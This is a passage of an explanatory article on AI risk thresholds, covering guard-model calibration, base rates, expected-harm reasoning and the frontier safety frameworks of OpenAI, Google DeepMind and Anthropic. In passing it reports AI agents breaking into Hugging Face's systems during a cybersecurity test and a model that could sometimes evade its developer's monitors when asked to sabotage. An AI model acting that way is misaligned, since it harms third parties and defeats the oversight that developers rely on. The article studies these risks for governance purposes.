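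The test set has 279 queries with more than one response. For each, the researchers compared the order of the probabilities with the order of the severity levels. The two orders didn't match in 56 queries (20%) for Llama Guard 3, 70 (25%) for MD-Judge and 80 (29%) for BingoGuard. Random scores would have produced a mismatch at least half the time, so the probabilities carry some information about severity. But they aren't reliable enough to replace severity levels, because a company that used them to find the worst response to a query would quite often pick the wrong one.

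This isn't necessarily a fault in the models, because a perfect confidence score would be close to 1 for any clear violation of the policy, mild or severe. The way to get severity from a guard model is to train it to predict severity. BingoGuard, which was trained this way, had an average F1 of 78.4 across the levels, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o given five examples. BingoGuard was trained on the same definitions used in the test, so the gap might shrink on another company's scale. Severity training made almost no difference to how well it separated safe from unsafe responses. It detected 79.2% of harmful responses with the training and 78.9% without it.

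### Are the scores calibrated?

A confidence score can still be useful in a decision if it is calibrated. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models from 2023 and 2024 on 12 public datasets. They grouped the predictions by confidence and measured the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. A group with 95% average confidence and 75% accuracy has a gap of 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

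Every model had an average calibration error above 10 points. WildGuard had the lowest error on user prompts, at 14.4, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%, far more than their accuracy justified. A model could also be accurate but badly calibrated. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 and a calibration error of 34.9.

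The error also depended heavily on which model had written the response. Llama Guard 2 had an error of 5.8 on responses from Qwen and 39.4 on those from Zephyr. WildGuard ranged from 9.2 to 37.3, and a guard model from the HarmBench project ranged from 3.0 to 30.1. Some of this variation may be noise, because dividing the data among ten response models left fewer examples for each. Still, the variation suggests that a company should recheck its guard model's calibration when it changes its chatbot.

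Liu and colleagues then tried three calibration methods that don't require retraining. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant. With a constant of 2, the score of 0.90 in the earlier example would fall to 0.75, and "unsafe" would still be the more likely label. Contextual calibration measures a model's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. Batch calibration estimates the bias from a large batch of unlabelled messages instead. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points for four of the models.

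| Guard model and task | No repair | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, prompts | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |
| HarmBench-Mistral, responses | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge, responses | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

The three recalibration methods improved calibration slightly for some models and made it much worse for others. All three worsened it for MD-Judge, the best-calibrated model on responses. The test put temperature scaling at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose its constant using one small dataset and applied it to all the others. A company with labelled examples of its own traffic could expect better results.

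*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model, LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of a message and tries to reconstruct them twice, once assuming the message is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The score depends on which assumption predicts the hidden words better. The model therefore has to account for the whole message, not just a phrase such as "credit card details", which could flip the verdict of older guard models depending on where it appeared. LLaDA-Guard was better calibrated than Qwen3Guard, with an error of 8.75 points compared with 13.84.

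A guard model's score can also change when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained models to give paraphrases similar scores, which improved their calibration too. *ProbGuard* (2026) estimates the risk before a chatbot has finished its response, using the probabilities the chatbot assigns to possible next words. It had better Brier scores and lower calibration errors than earlier methods on nearly all the datasets and chatbots tested. These results suggest that researchers can reduce calibration error, but an error of nearly 9 points is still far too large for decisions that depend on whether a probability is 1% or 5%.

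### A score of 0.9 when unsafe messages are rare

A classifier calibrated on a benchmark won't stay calibrated on a service where unsafe messages are much rarer. The formula that converts LLaDA-Guard's score to a probability assumes that safe and unsafe messages are equally common, and its training set contained equal numbers of each. Many benchmarks also have a far higher share of unsafe messages than ordinary traffic does.

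Suppose 9% of unsafe messages and 1% of safe ones get a score of about 0.9. In a test with 100 messages of each kind, nine unsafe messages and one safe message would get that score. Nine out of ten are unsafe, so the score is calibrated on this test. Now suppose the company uses the same model on 100,000 messages, of which only 100 are unsafe. Nine unsafe messages and 999 safe ones would get the same score, so the chance that any one of them is unsafe is 9/1,008, or about 0.9%.

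If a score corresponds to a 90% chance that a message is unsafe when safe and unsafe messages are equally common, it multiplies the odds that the message is unsafe by nine, whatever those odds were before.

| Share of all messages that are unsafe | Chance that a message with a score of 0.9 is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

When one message in 1,000 is unsafe, a company that wants to be 90% sure a message is unsafe needs a score of about 0.9999. The difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 then matters a great deal, and the overconfident models put most of their predictions in this part of the scale.

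Shares this low are realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.07–0.08% of content views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21%. These are shares of what people view, not of what they post. The share of unsafe requests to a chatbot could be quite different, and it will vary with who uses the chatbot.

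The table may be too pessimistic, because safe messages in real use may differ from those in the test. Benchmarks often include safe messages that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, whereas most real messages are about topics like recipes and spreadsheets. If only 0.01% of safe messages scored around 0.9, the company would see about 10 false alarms for every 9 unsafe messages, and the chance that a message with that score is unsafe would be 47%. The company can find out only by labeling a random sample of real messages with scores near the threshold. If about half were unsafe, 200 labels would be enough to measure the share to within about 7 percentage points.

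### Combining probability with harm

Suppose a company does have good estimates of how likely each of two messages is to lead to harm, and that blocking a message counts as a loss of 50 units, as in the earlier examples.

| Message | Probability of harm | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Possible request for help with an attack | 0.02 | 10,000 | 200 |

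The company should allow the insult and block the second message, for a total expected loss of 9 + 50 = 59 units. A filter that blocks every message whose probability is above 0.5 would block the insult and allow the second message, for an expected loss of 50 + 200 = 250 units.

A filter that blocks a message if either its probability or its severity is high, like Google Cloud's default method, would block both messages, for a loss of 100. This is much better than using probability alone, but the filter would also block a message with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing the same 10,000 units of harm, which has an expected harm of only 1. The filter ignores how a very low probability offsets a high severity. Multiplying the two numbers would account for this, but Google Cloud's severity score runs from 0 to 1 and isn't in units of harm, so the product would not be an expected harm.

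The 0.9 and 0.02 are probabilities that harm happens, so a company can't just replace them with a guard model's scores. If a message scores 0.9 and could lead to 10,000 units of harm, multiplying the two gives 9,000 units. But if one message in 1,000 is unsafe, the chance that this one is unsafe may be only 0.9%, as in the table above. If one in 100 such unsafe messages then leads to the harm, the expected harm is 0.009 × 0.01 × 10,000, or about 0.9 units, which makes the first estimate 10,000 times too high. A company can use labelled samples to measure the chance that a message with a given score is unsafe. The chance that an unsafe message leads to harm is much harder to measure because, as noted earlier, moderators seldom learn what a user did next.

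### Where do the weights come from?

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) attempts to score harm directly. It prompts a language model to list everyone who might be affected if a chatbot complied with a user's request, the actions that could harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. The language model then labels each effect by its likelihood (low, medium or high), its extent (minor, significant, substantial or major) and whether it would be immediate.

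If a user asks a chatbot why businesses shouldn't hire homeless people, for example, the harms include discrimination against homeless people. One possible benefit is that government agencies use the chatbot's harmful answer as evidence for better regulation. The analysis of a typical request lists more than ten affected groups, with several actions for each group and several effects for each action.

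The system turns each label into a weight, multiplies the weights for each effect, and adds up the results:

harmfulness = sum over all effects of (type of action × likelihood × extent × immediacy),

with benefits counting as negative and at a discount. This looks very much like expected harm. Unlike the score of an ordinary guard model, it can also be taken apart, so a user can see which effects made a request look dangerous and change a weight they disagree with. On public benchmarks of user prompts it had an average F1 score of 0.81, while the other moderation systems in the comparison were below 0.72.

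But the weights don't come from any measurement of harm. Li and colleagues took 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones from an existing dataset and chose the 28 weights and discounts that best reproduced those labels. The results are odd if we read them as judgements about harm:

- An effect with a low likelihood has a weight close to zero, however bad it would be.
- Minor harms count for almost nothing, but significant, substantial and major harms all count the same.
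- Defamation has the highest weight of any type of action, ahead of harm to children.
- A benefit counts for 7.59% as much as a comparable harm.

Few people would choose these weights deliberately, because they make sense only for predicting which prompts the dataset's makers had called harmful. With these weights, the possible request for help with an attack in the example above would score near zero because its likelihood is low, while the insult would count in full if its effect was at least significant. A system built to weigh consequences would therefore behave much like the confidence filter that made the wrong decision on both messages.

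The sum also depends on how finely the language model divides the effects. If it lists "employees" and "job applicants" separately, the same harm may count twice. Li and colleagues found that the number of listed effects varied between models and treated this as a reason to combine several models to cover more possible harms.

These problems come from the fitted weights and the way the system counts effects. A company could change both and keep the structure. It could take the likelihoods from data where it has any, and set the extents in a common unit so that a major harm counted for, say, a thousand times as much as a minor one. Li and colleagues allow for weights that follow a policy instead of labelled examples. Defending each number would be harder than fitting them all to 500 prompts, but the value judgements would at least be open to criticism.

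### Severity and confidence at Meta

Meta used both severity and confidence when it changed how it enforces its rules on Facebook and Instagram in January 2025. Its automated systems would continue to search for illegal content and high-severity violations, such as those involving terrorism or drugs. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. It also said it would require much more confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it.

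Under an expected-harm rule, it makes sense to search hardest for the most severe violations, because they are worth acting on at a lower probability. Requiring more confidence for everything would work against this by raising the threshold for the most harmful posts too. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much Meta raised the threshold for each kind of content, and its published figures don't include the thresholds.

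The early results show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States while the prevalence of most kinds of violation stayed largely unchanged. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that violent and graphic content had become more common on Facebook. The table combines Engadget's figures with Meta's later ones, including those in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

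| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |

The prevalence roughly tripled, but the policy doesn't explain all of the increase. Meta attributed the first rise partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more of this content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) again cited the changes meant to reduce mistakes and described measures to limit the damage. The company attributed the fall at the end of 2025 to adjustments in its detection technology, and the latest rise to real-world events. Nobody outside Meta can separate these causes using the published numbers.

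Meta's error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. In mid-2026, about 9% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were mistakes. Yet in the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts on Facebook and Instagram. The first figure matters more to someone whose post has been removed, and the second to someone wondering how much speech the system suppresses overall.

None of these figures is weighted by harm. A view of a mildly gruesome photograph could add as much to a prevalence count as a view of a video that incites a killing. Judging the January change by its expected harm would require Meta to publish its misses and mistakes by severity, with an estimate of how much worse each level is than the one below.

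## How do frontier safety frameworks set their levels?

A company deciding whether to release a powerful new model looks at what the model can do, because it can't count the epidemics or power cuts the model might cause the way Meta can count views of violent posts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

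### How a level triggers a safeguard

To use a capability level, a company describes a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and applies stronger safeguards to any model that has it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts by defining severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI then works out how a model could lead to such harm and describes the ability that would make it meaningfully more likely. A danger gets levels only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can test for it. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Help with nuclear weapons doesn't qualify, so it is on a list for further research.

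OpenAI's framework has two levels. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal committee recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra, for the model's cybersecurity abilities. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In tests led by experts, OpenAI found that Astra could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer running it. Astra could also combine several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The framework doesn't define "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether these results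 were enough.

Safeguards for the Critical level did not exist yet, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, when it could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in some training and a longer one for the company's largest planned run. OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28, declared Astra Critical on September 1 and released it two days later.

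OpenAI's reasons for these pauses also included an incident in which its AI agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. We therefore can't tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed development.

OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. Neither result is a probability of severe harm, so readers can't tell how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept.

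OpenAI tightened its security more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra was Critical. Acting on a mere possibility makes sense under the cost-loss rule if the precautions are a small burden compared with the potential harm. But "cannot rule out" doesn't specify a probability, and no test can completely rule out a dangerous ability.

Testing can also come too late, because a model may improve between one assessment and the next. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore sets alert thresholds slightly below its main levels. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the main level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may reset the alert. Resetting it makes sense if the alert was too sensitive, but the framework doesn't limit how often the company can do so.

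### The current wording

The levels that OpenAI used to rate Astra date from April 2025. The company promised in August 2026 to revise the framework, and it was still working on one for training when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on September 28. The 2025 levels are:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |
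| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

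High and Critical differ in kind as well as degree. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical model could create a new one with no ready precedent. The definitions don't make Critical a fixed number of times worse than High.

Google DeepMind published the current version of its frontier safety framework, 3.1, in April 2026. The framework's main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

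| Area | Critical capability level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to have the same result | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
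| AI research: acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, for protecting a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft. Google DeepMind thinks that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that reaches the cyber level, but it recommends only security level 2+ because defenders could adapt and stronger security would slow innovation. Google DeepMind is weighing C against p × L, the two sides of the cost-loss rule, without giving a figure for either.

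Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **Non-novel weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **Novel weapons.** The model can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons as destructive as COVID-19 or worse. With its help, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes could do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

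A model crosses Anthropic's AI research threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automated research could plausibly explain much of the speedup. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally give a ninefold gain each year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

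Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and ability to carry out catastrophic sabotage. For every threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

### What the levels measure

The companies all refer to thresholds, but their thresholds measure different things. None of the thresholds provides everything needed to estimate harm.

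| What the threshold measures | Example | What an estimate of harm would also need |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do by itself | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Who would use the ability, how often, and with what damage |
| How much a model helps a person | Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons | How many people would try, and how harmful an attack would be |
| The pace of AI research | Google DeepMind's acceleration level | What harm the faster pace would lead to |
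| Additional expected harm | Google DeepMind's cyber level | A figure for "severe scale", and the probabilities |

The last row comes closest to expected harm, which is what decision-makers need. But Google DeepMind gives no number of deaths, no probability and no minimum for the increase. Taken literally, its definition would cover a model that raised the chance of a very large attack by one in a trillion. The company presumably means an increase big enough to matter, and its evaluators have to decide how big that is.

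The word "additional" also requires a starting point for comparison. For Google DeepMind's misuse levels, it is a world without generative AI. For OpenAI's High level for biology, it is the tools available in 2021, and for Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, it is the best AI models of 2023. A fixed starting point is useful because if a company compared each model only with the previous one, its models might never cross a threshold, however far they advanced in total.

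When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it may also compare the model with others already available. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Each company could reason this way while the total risk remained high. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

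Companies can also set very different thresholds for the same danger. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so a tripling would cross it but fall well short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind requires a "substantial" acceleration and gives no number.

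OpenAI calls its fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has already begun by the time anyone can measure it. Its leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. Anthropic tries to avoid this delay by also counting a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

One company may have no threshold for a danger that another tracks. In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same test but met no cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy had none. Version 3.4 of the policy doesn't have one either. Comparing only the labels would have made GPT-5.5 seem more capable at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview.

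The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on April 2 made clear that the company could pause development or deployment even when the policy didn't require it. But without a cyber threshold, outsiders had no agreed point at which to expect stronger safeguards.

### Which outcomes share a level

OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no upper limit. An attack that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 20 million would both count as severe, although the second is 10,000 times as deadly. Cox described the same range compression in risk matrices.

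A level can also group very different abilities. A model is Critical for biology if it can help an expert invent a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. It is also Critical if it can make a regulated pathogen without human help, even though that pathogen could be far less deadly.

OpenAI also uses the same levels for chemical and biological weapons, although it considers biological ones potentially more severe. It prioritizes biological tests and uses the results as indicators for both. It could therefore underrate a model that was unusually good at chemistry, unless other tests revealed that skill.

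Blackwell's result implies that putting different dangers in the same level does no harm when the same response suits all of them. For example, a company should probably refuse to help with either kind of weapon. But how long it should delay a release to improve its safeguards depends on the size of the danger. A year's delay might be too long to prevent a small chance of 2,000 deaths but well worth it to prevent the same chance of 20 million.

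### What happens just below a level

A model just below a level doesn't trigger that level's safeguards. If a model reaches none of Google DeepMind's levels, the company considers it acceptable for further development and release, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company does apply some safeguards before a model reaches a level, as part of its normal development.

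The drop in requirements can be much steeper than the drop in danger. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a 1-percentage-point increase in an attacker's chance of success, and it has two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in an attacker's chance of success | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Would-be attackers with access | 50 | 5 |
| Expected extra successful attacks | 0.4 | 0.06 |

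Only Model B crosses the threshold, although Model A would lead to nearly seven times as many attacks because more attackers can use it. Google DeepMind considers how widely it will deploy a model, but mainly after the model has reached a level, when it judges the model's safeguards.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) refined its critical levels to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance. Version 3.1 of its framework then added lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for dangers that are significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control.

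Cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked level. A model just below the critical level for either could still reach an alert threshold, which leads to an assessment and a response plan but not necessarily to new safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework for relying on the company's judgement, with little outside accountability. That judgement matters more when a small difference in a model's rating greatly changes its safeguards.

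### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A company could avoid many of these problems by setting a limit on risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined this option in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which has the same title as the OECD account of expert discussions. They compared three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | What it is based on | Example | Suggested use |
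|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations, in the EU's AI Act | An early filter for models that need closer scrutiny |
| Capability | What the model can do | OpenAI's High and Critical levels | The main trigger for safeguards |
| Risk | The likelihood and size of harm | A maximum increase in the chance that criminals use the model to cause a given amount of damage | A basis for setting capability thresholds |

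Training compute is easy to measure and to predict before training begins, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide, and developers can still test them. People ultimately care about risk, and other industries set limits on it directly. In Britain's nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

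A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once a valuable model is ready, that whatever risk it poses must be acceptable. Because the limit specifies a result instead of a method, the company can still replace a safeguard with a better one. If the same limit applies to different dangers, the company can also divide its safety budget among them consistently.

The main objection is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Companies would also have an incentive to produce low ones. And someone would have to decide how much harm to accept in return for the benefits of a technology with so many uses. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide this.

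They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands of people, and that 20 groups attempt such an attack each year. A model could then be allowed to raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 200,000, since 20 × 1/200,000 is 1/10,000. Experts would try to work out which abilities would help a group that much, and those abilities would become the capability threshold. If safeguards kept nine groups in ten from using the model, the permitted increase for each remaining group would be ten times as large.

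This method is weak because it depends on how many groups would make the attempt, which nobody knows well. If 200 groups made the attempt instead of 20, the permitted increase would fall to 1 in 2 million. Either increase is also far too small to measure in a trial. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform companies' decisions but not determine them, and that companies decide mainly by capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agrees.

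SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, objects that capabilities are not the same as harms. The same hacking ability could do great damage this year and much less next year, once defenders have used similar models to fix their software, but a threshold based only on that ability would not change.

The objection is sound, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities. It is also compatible with Koessler and colleagues' recommendation that companies derive capability thresholds from a stated limit on risk instead of treating the thresholds as limits in their own right.

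The three frameworks described here express such limits in words, not numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently" minimise risk, and Google DeepMind requires an "acceptable" level of it. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers won't become "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe. These words serve as risk thresholds, but two people who accept the same wording could still differ a hundredfold on the probability.

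Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and it has to explain why the benefits justify that risk. This brings the decision closer to a comparison of expected harms and benefits, although the policy doesn't require a probability.

### When companies reword their thresholds

Words like these also make it hard to tell whether a model has reached a level. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic said that its lower biological threshold was hard to judge. This uncertainty matters less because the company already has the protections that threshold calls for, including classifiers that guard against misuse, and plans to maintain or improve them. It doesn't need to know exactly whether a model has reached the threshold if it would use the same safeguards either way.

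The AI research threshold has been harder to assess. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, so that safety wouldn't depend entirely on those assessments.

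Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, and it has since changed the AI research threshold twice. The February text referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which could mean either twice as much progress in AI capabilities or twice as much output from each researcher. In April, Anthropic specified the first meaning. The choice matters because doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress.

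The July revision considered a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools double it, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but someone who wanted to know how much AI research already depended on AI would want this case to count.

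Anthropic also reworded its higher biological threshold in May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text described helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic regards the new text as a clarification. The change could still affect a rating, because a model that greatly helped such a team but couldn't replace a world-leading specialist might have met the old description and would not meet the new one.

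Developers may revise their thresholds in good faith, since the first ones described abilities that no model had yet shown, and Anthropic publishes a log of its changes. But a model that was below a threshold in February and another that was below it in August may have passed different tests of danger. Estimates of harm would also change over time, but readers could compare the old and new figures if the units stayed the same.

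Anthropic has changed both the wording of its thresholds and how it tests for them. Until October 2024, its policy relied on evaluations specified in advance. The company replaced these with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. Evaluators can now use their best current tests, but outsiders can no longer check a rating against a pass mark that the company set before seeing the results.

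## How firmly can an evaluation say that a threshold has been crossed?

To judge whether a model has reached a company's capability threshold, evaluators usually score each attempt at a task, average the scores, compare the average with some standard and give the model a level. Each step loses information, and evaluators often run so few attempts that chance could change the verdict.

### How results become grades

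The table shows four common ways to grade a dangerous ability.

| Method | How it works | What the grade leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | A program checks whether each attempt succeeded, for example whether a model found a secret file on a computer | How far the failed attempts got |
| Rubric | Experts list what a good answer should contain, and a person or a model awards points | Which points the answer missed |
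| Human baseline | Evaluators compare the model with the time experts need for the same tasks | How much experts differ from one another |
| Uplift trial | Researchers give some people access to a model and compare their success with that of people without it | What more skilled users could do |

Rubrics give partial credit, which can mislead. An attack plan that earns nine out of ten points scores 90%, even if the missing point makes the plan useless.

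The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a human baseline for hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not find the length at which the model starts to fail.

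Averaging also hides how results vary between attempts. Suppose two models each succeed in half of their attempts at ten tasks. The first always solves the same five tasks and never the others, while the second has an even chance at every task. An attacker who could try each task five times would solve five tasks with the first model and nearly all ten with the second.

Tests can mislead in many other ways. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied 26 benchmarks, listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead, and found significant risks in all 26 benchmarks. They scored each risk by multiplying its severity by its likelihood, both judged by experts, so their scores share some of the weaknesses of a risk matrix. When five of the researchers separately answered 196 questions about one benchmark, all five agreed on 117.

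### Ten runs on a simulated network

AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack. Its test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected results from this test. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but neither ever completed the attack, so both have a pass rate of zero. The table adds an exact 95% interval for each model's true completion rate.

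| Model | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs according to OpenAI's report on the model, though AISI later reported three. Based on two successes, its true success rate might be as low as one in 40 or as high as just over half. If the rate were at the low end of that interval, the model would complete two or more runs out of ten only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the high end, the model would complete two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Measuring a 20% rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 runs.

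A model that fails all ten runs may still be able to complete the attack. One that succeeds 20% of the time would fail all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of both Claude Opus models as below 5%, but the pass counts can't establish that. Bringing the top of the interval below 5% would take 72 runs without a success. The step counts offer some further reassurance, since the average run by Opus 4.6 got only halfway.

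A newer version of Mythos Preview completed six of ten runs, while the earlier version completed three of ten. If both versions had the same true success rate, nine successes in 20 runs would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten runs, which is stronger evidence of improvement because no model had completed that attack before.

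The same caution applies to comparisons between different companies' models. Anterola and colleagues say that Mythos Preview substantially exceeds GPT-5.5 on this test, because it succeeded in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. If two equally capable models had eight successes between them, their scores would differ by at least that much about 17% of the time. Mythos Preview is probably better, but ten runs each are too few to establish that.

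All these intervals cover only chance variation between repeated runs on one network, not the difference between that network and that of a real company with a security team.

### A rule that one success satisfies

Anterola and colleagues propose one threshold for all companies, based on this test. After a number of runs fixed in advance, a model would need stronger safeguards if the lower end of its exact interval was above zero. They chose this rule to keep the verdict from "turning on a single noisy draw".

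But the rule only requires at least one success. A model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed, so a single success always puts the lower end of the confidence interval above zero. The lower end is 0.25% for one success in ten runs and 0.0025% for one in 1,000.

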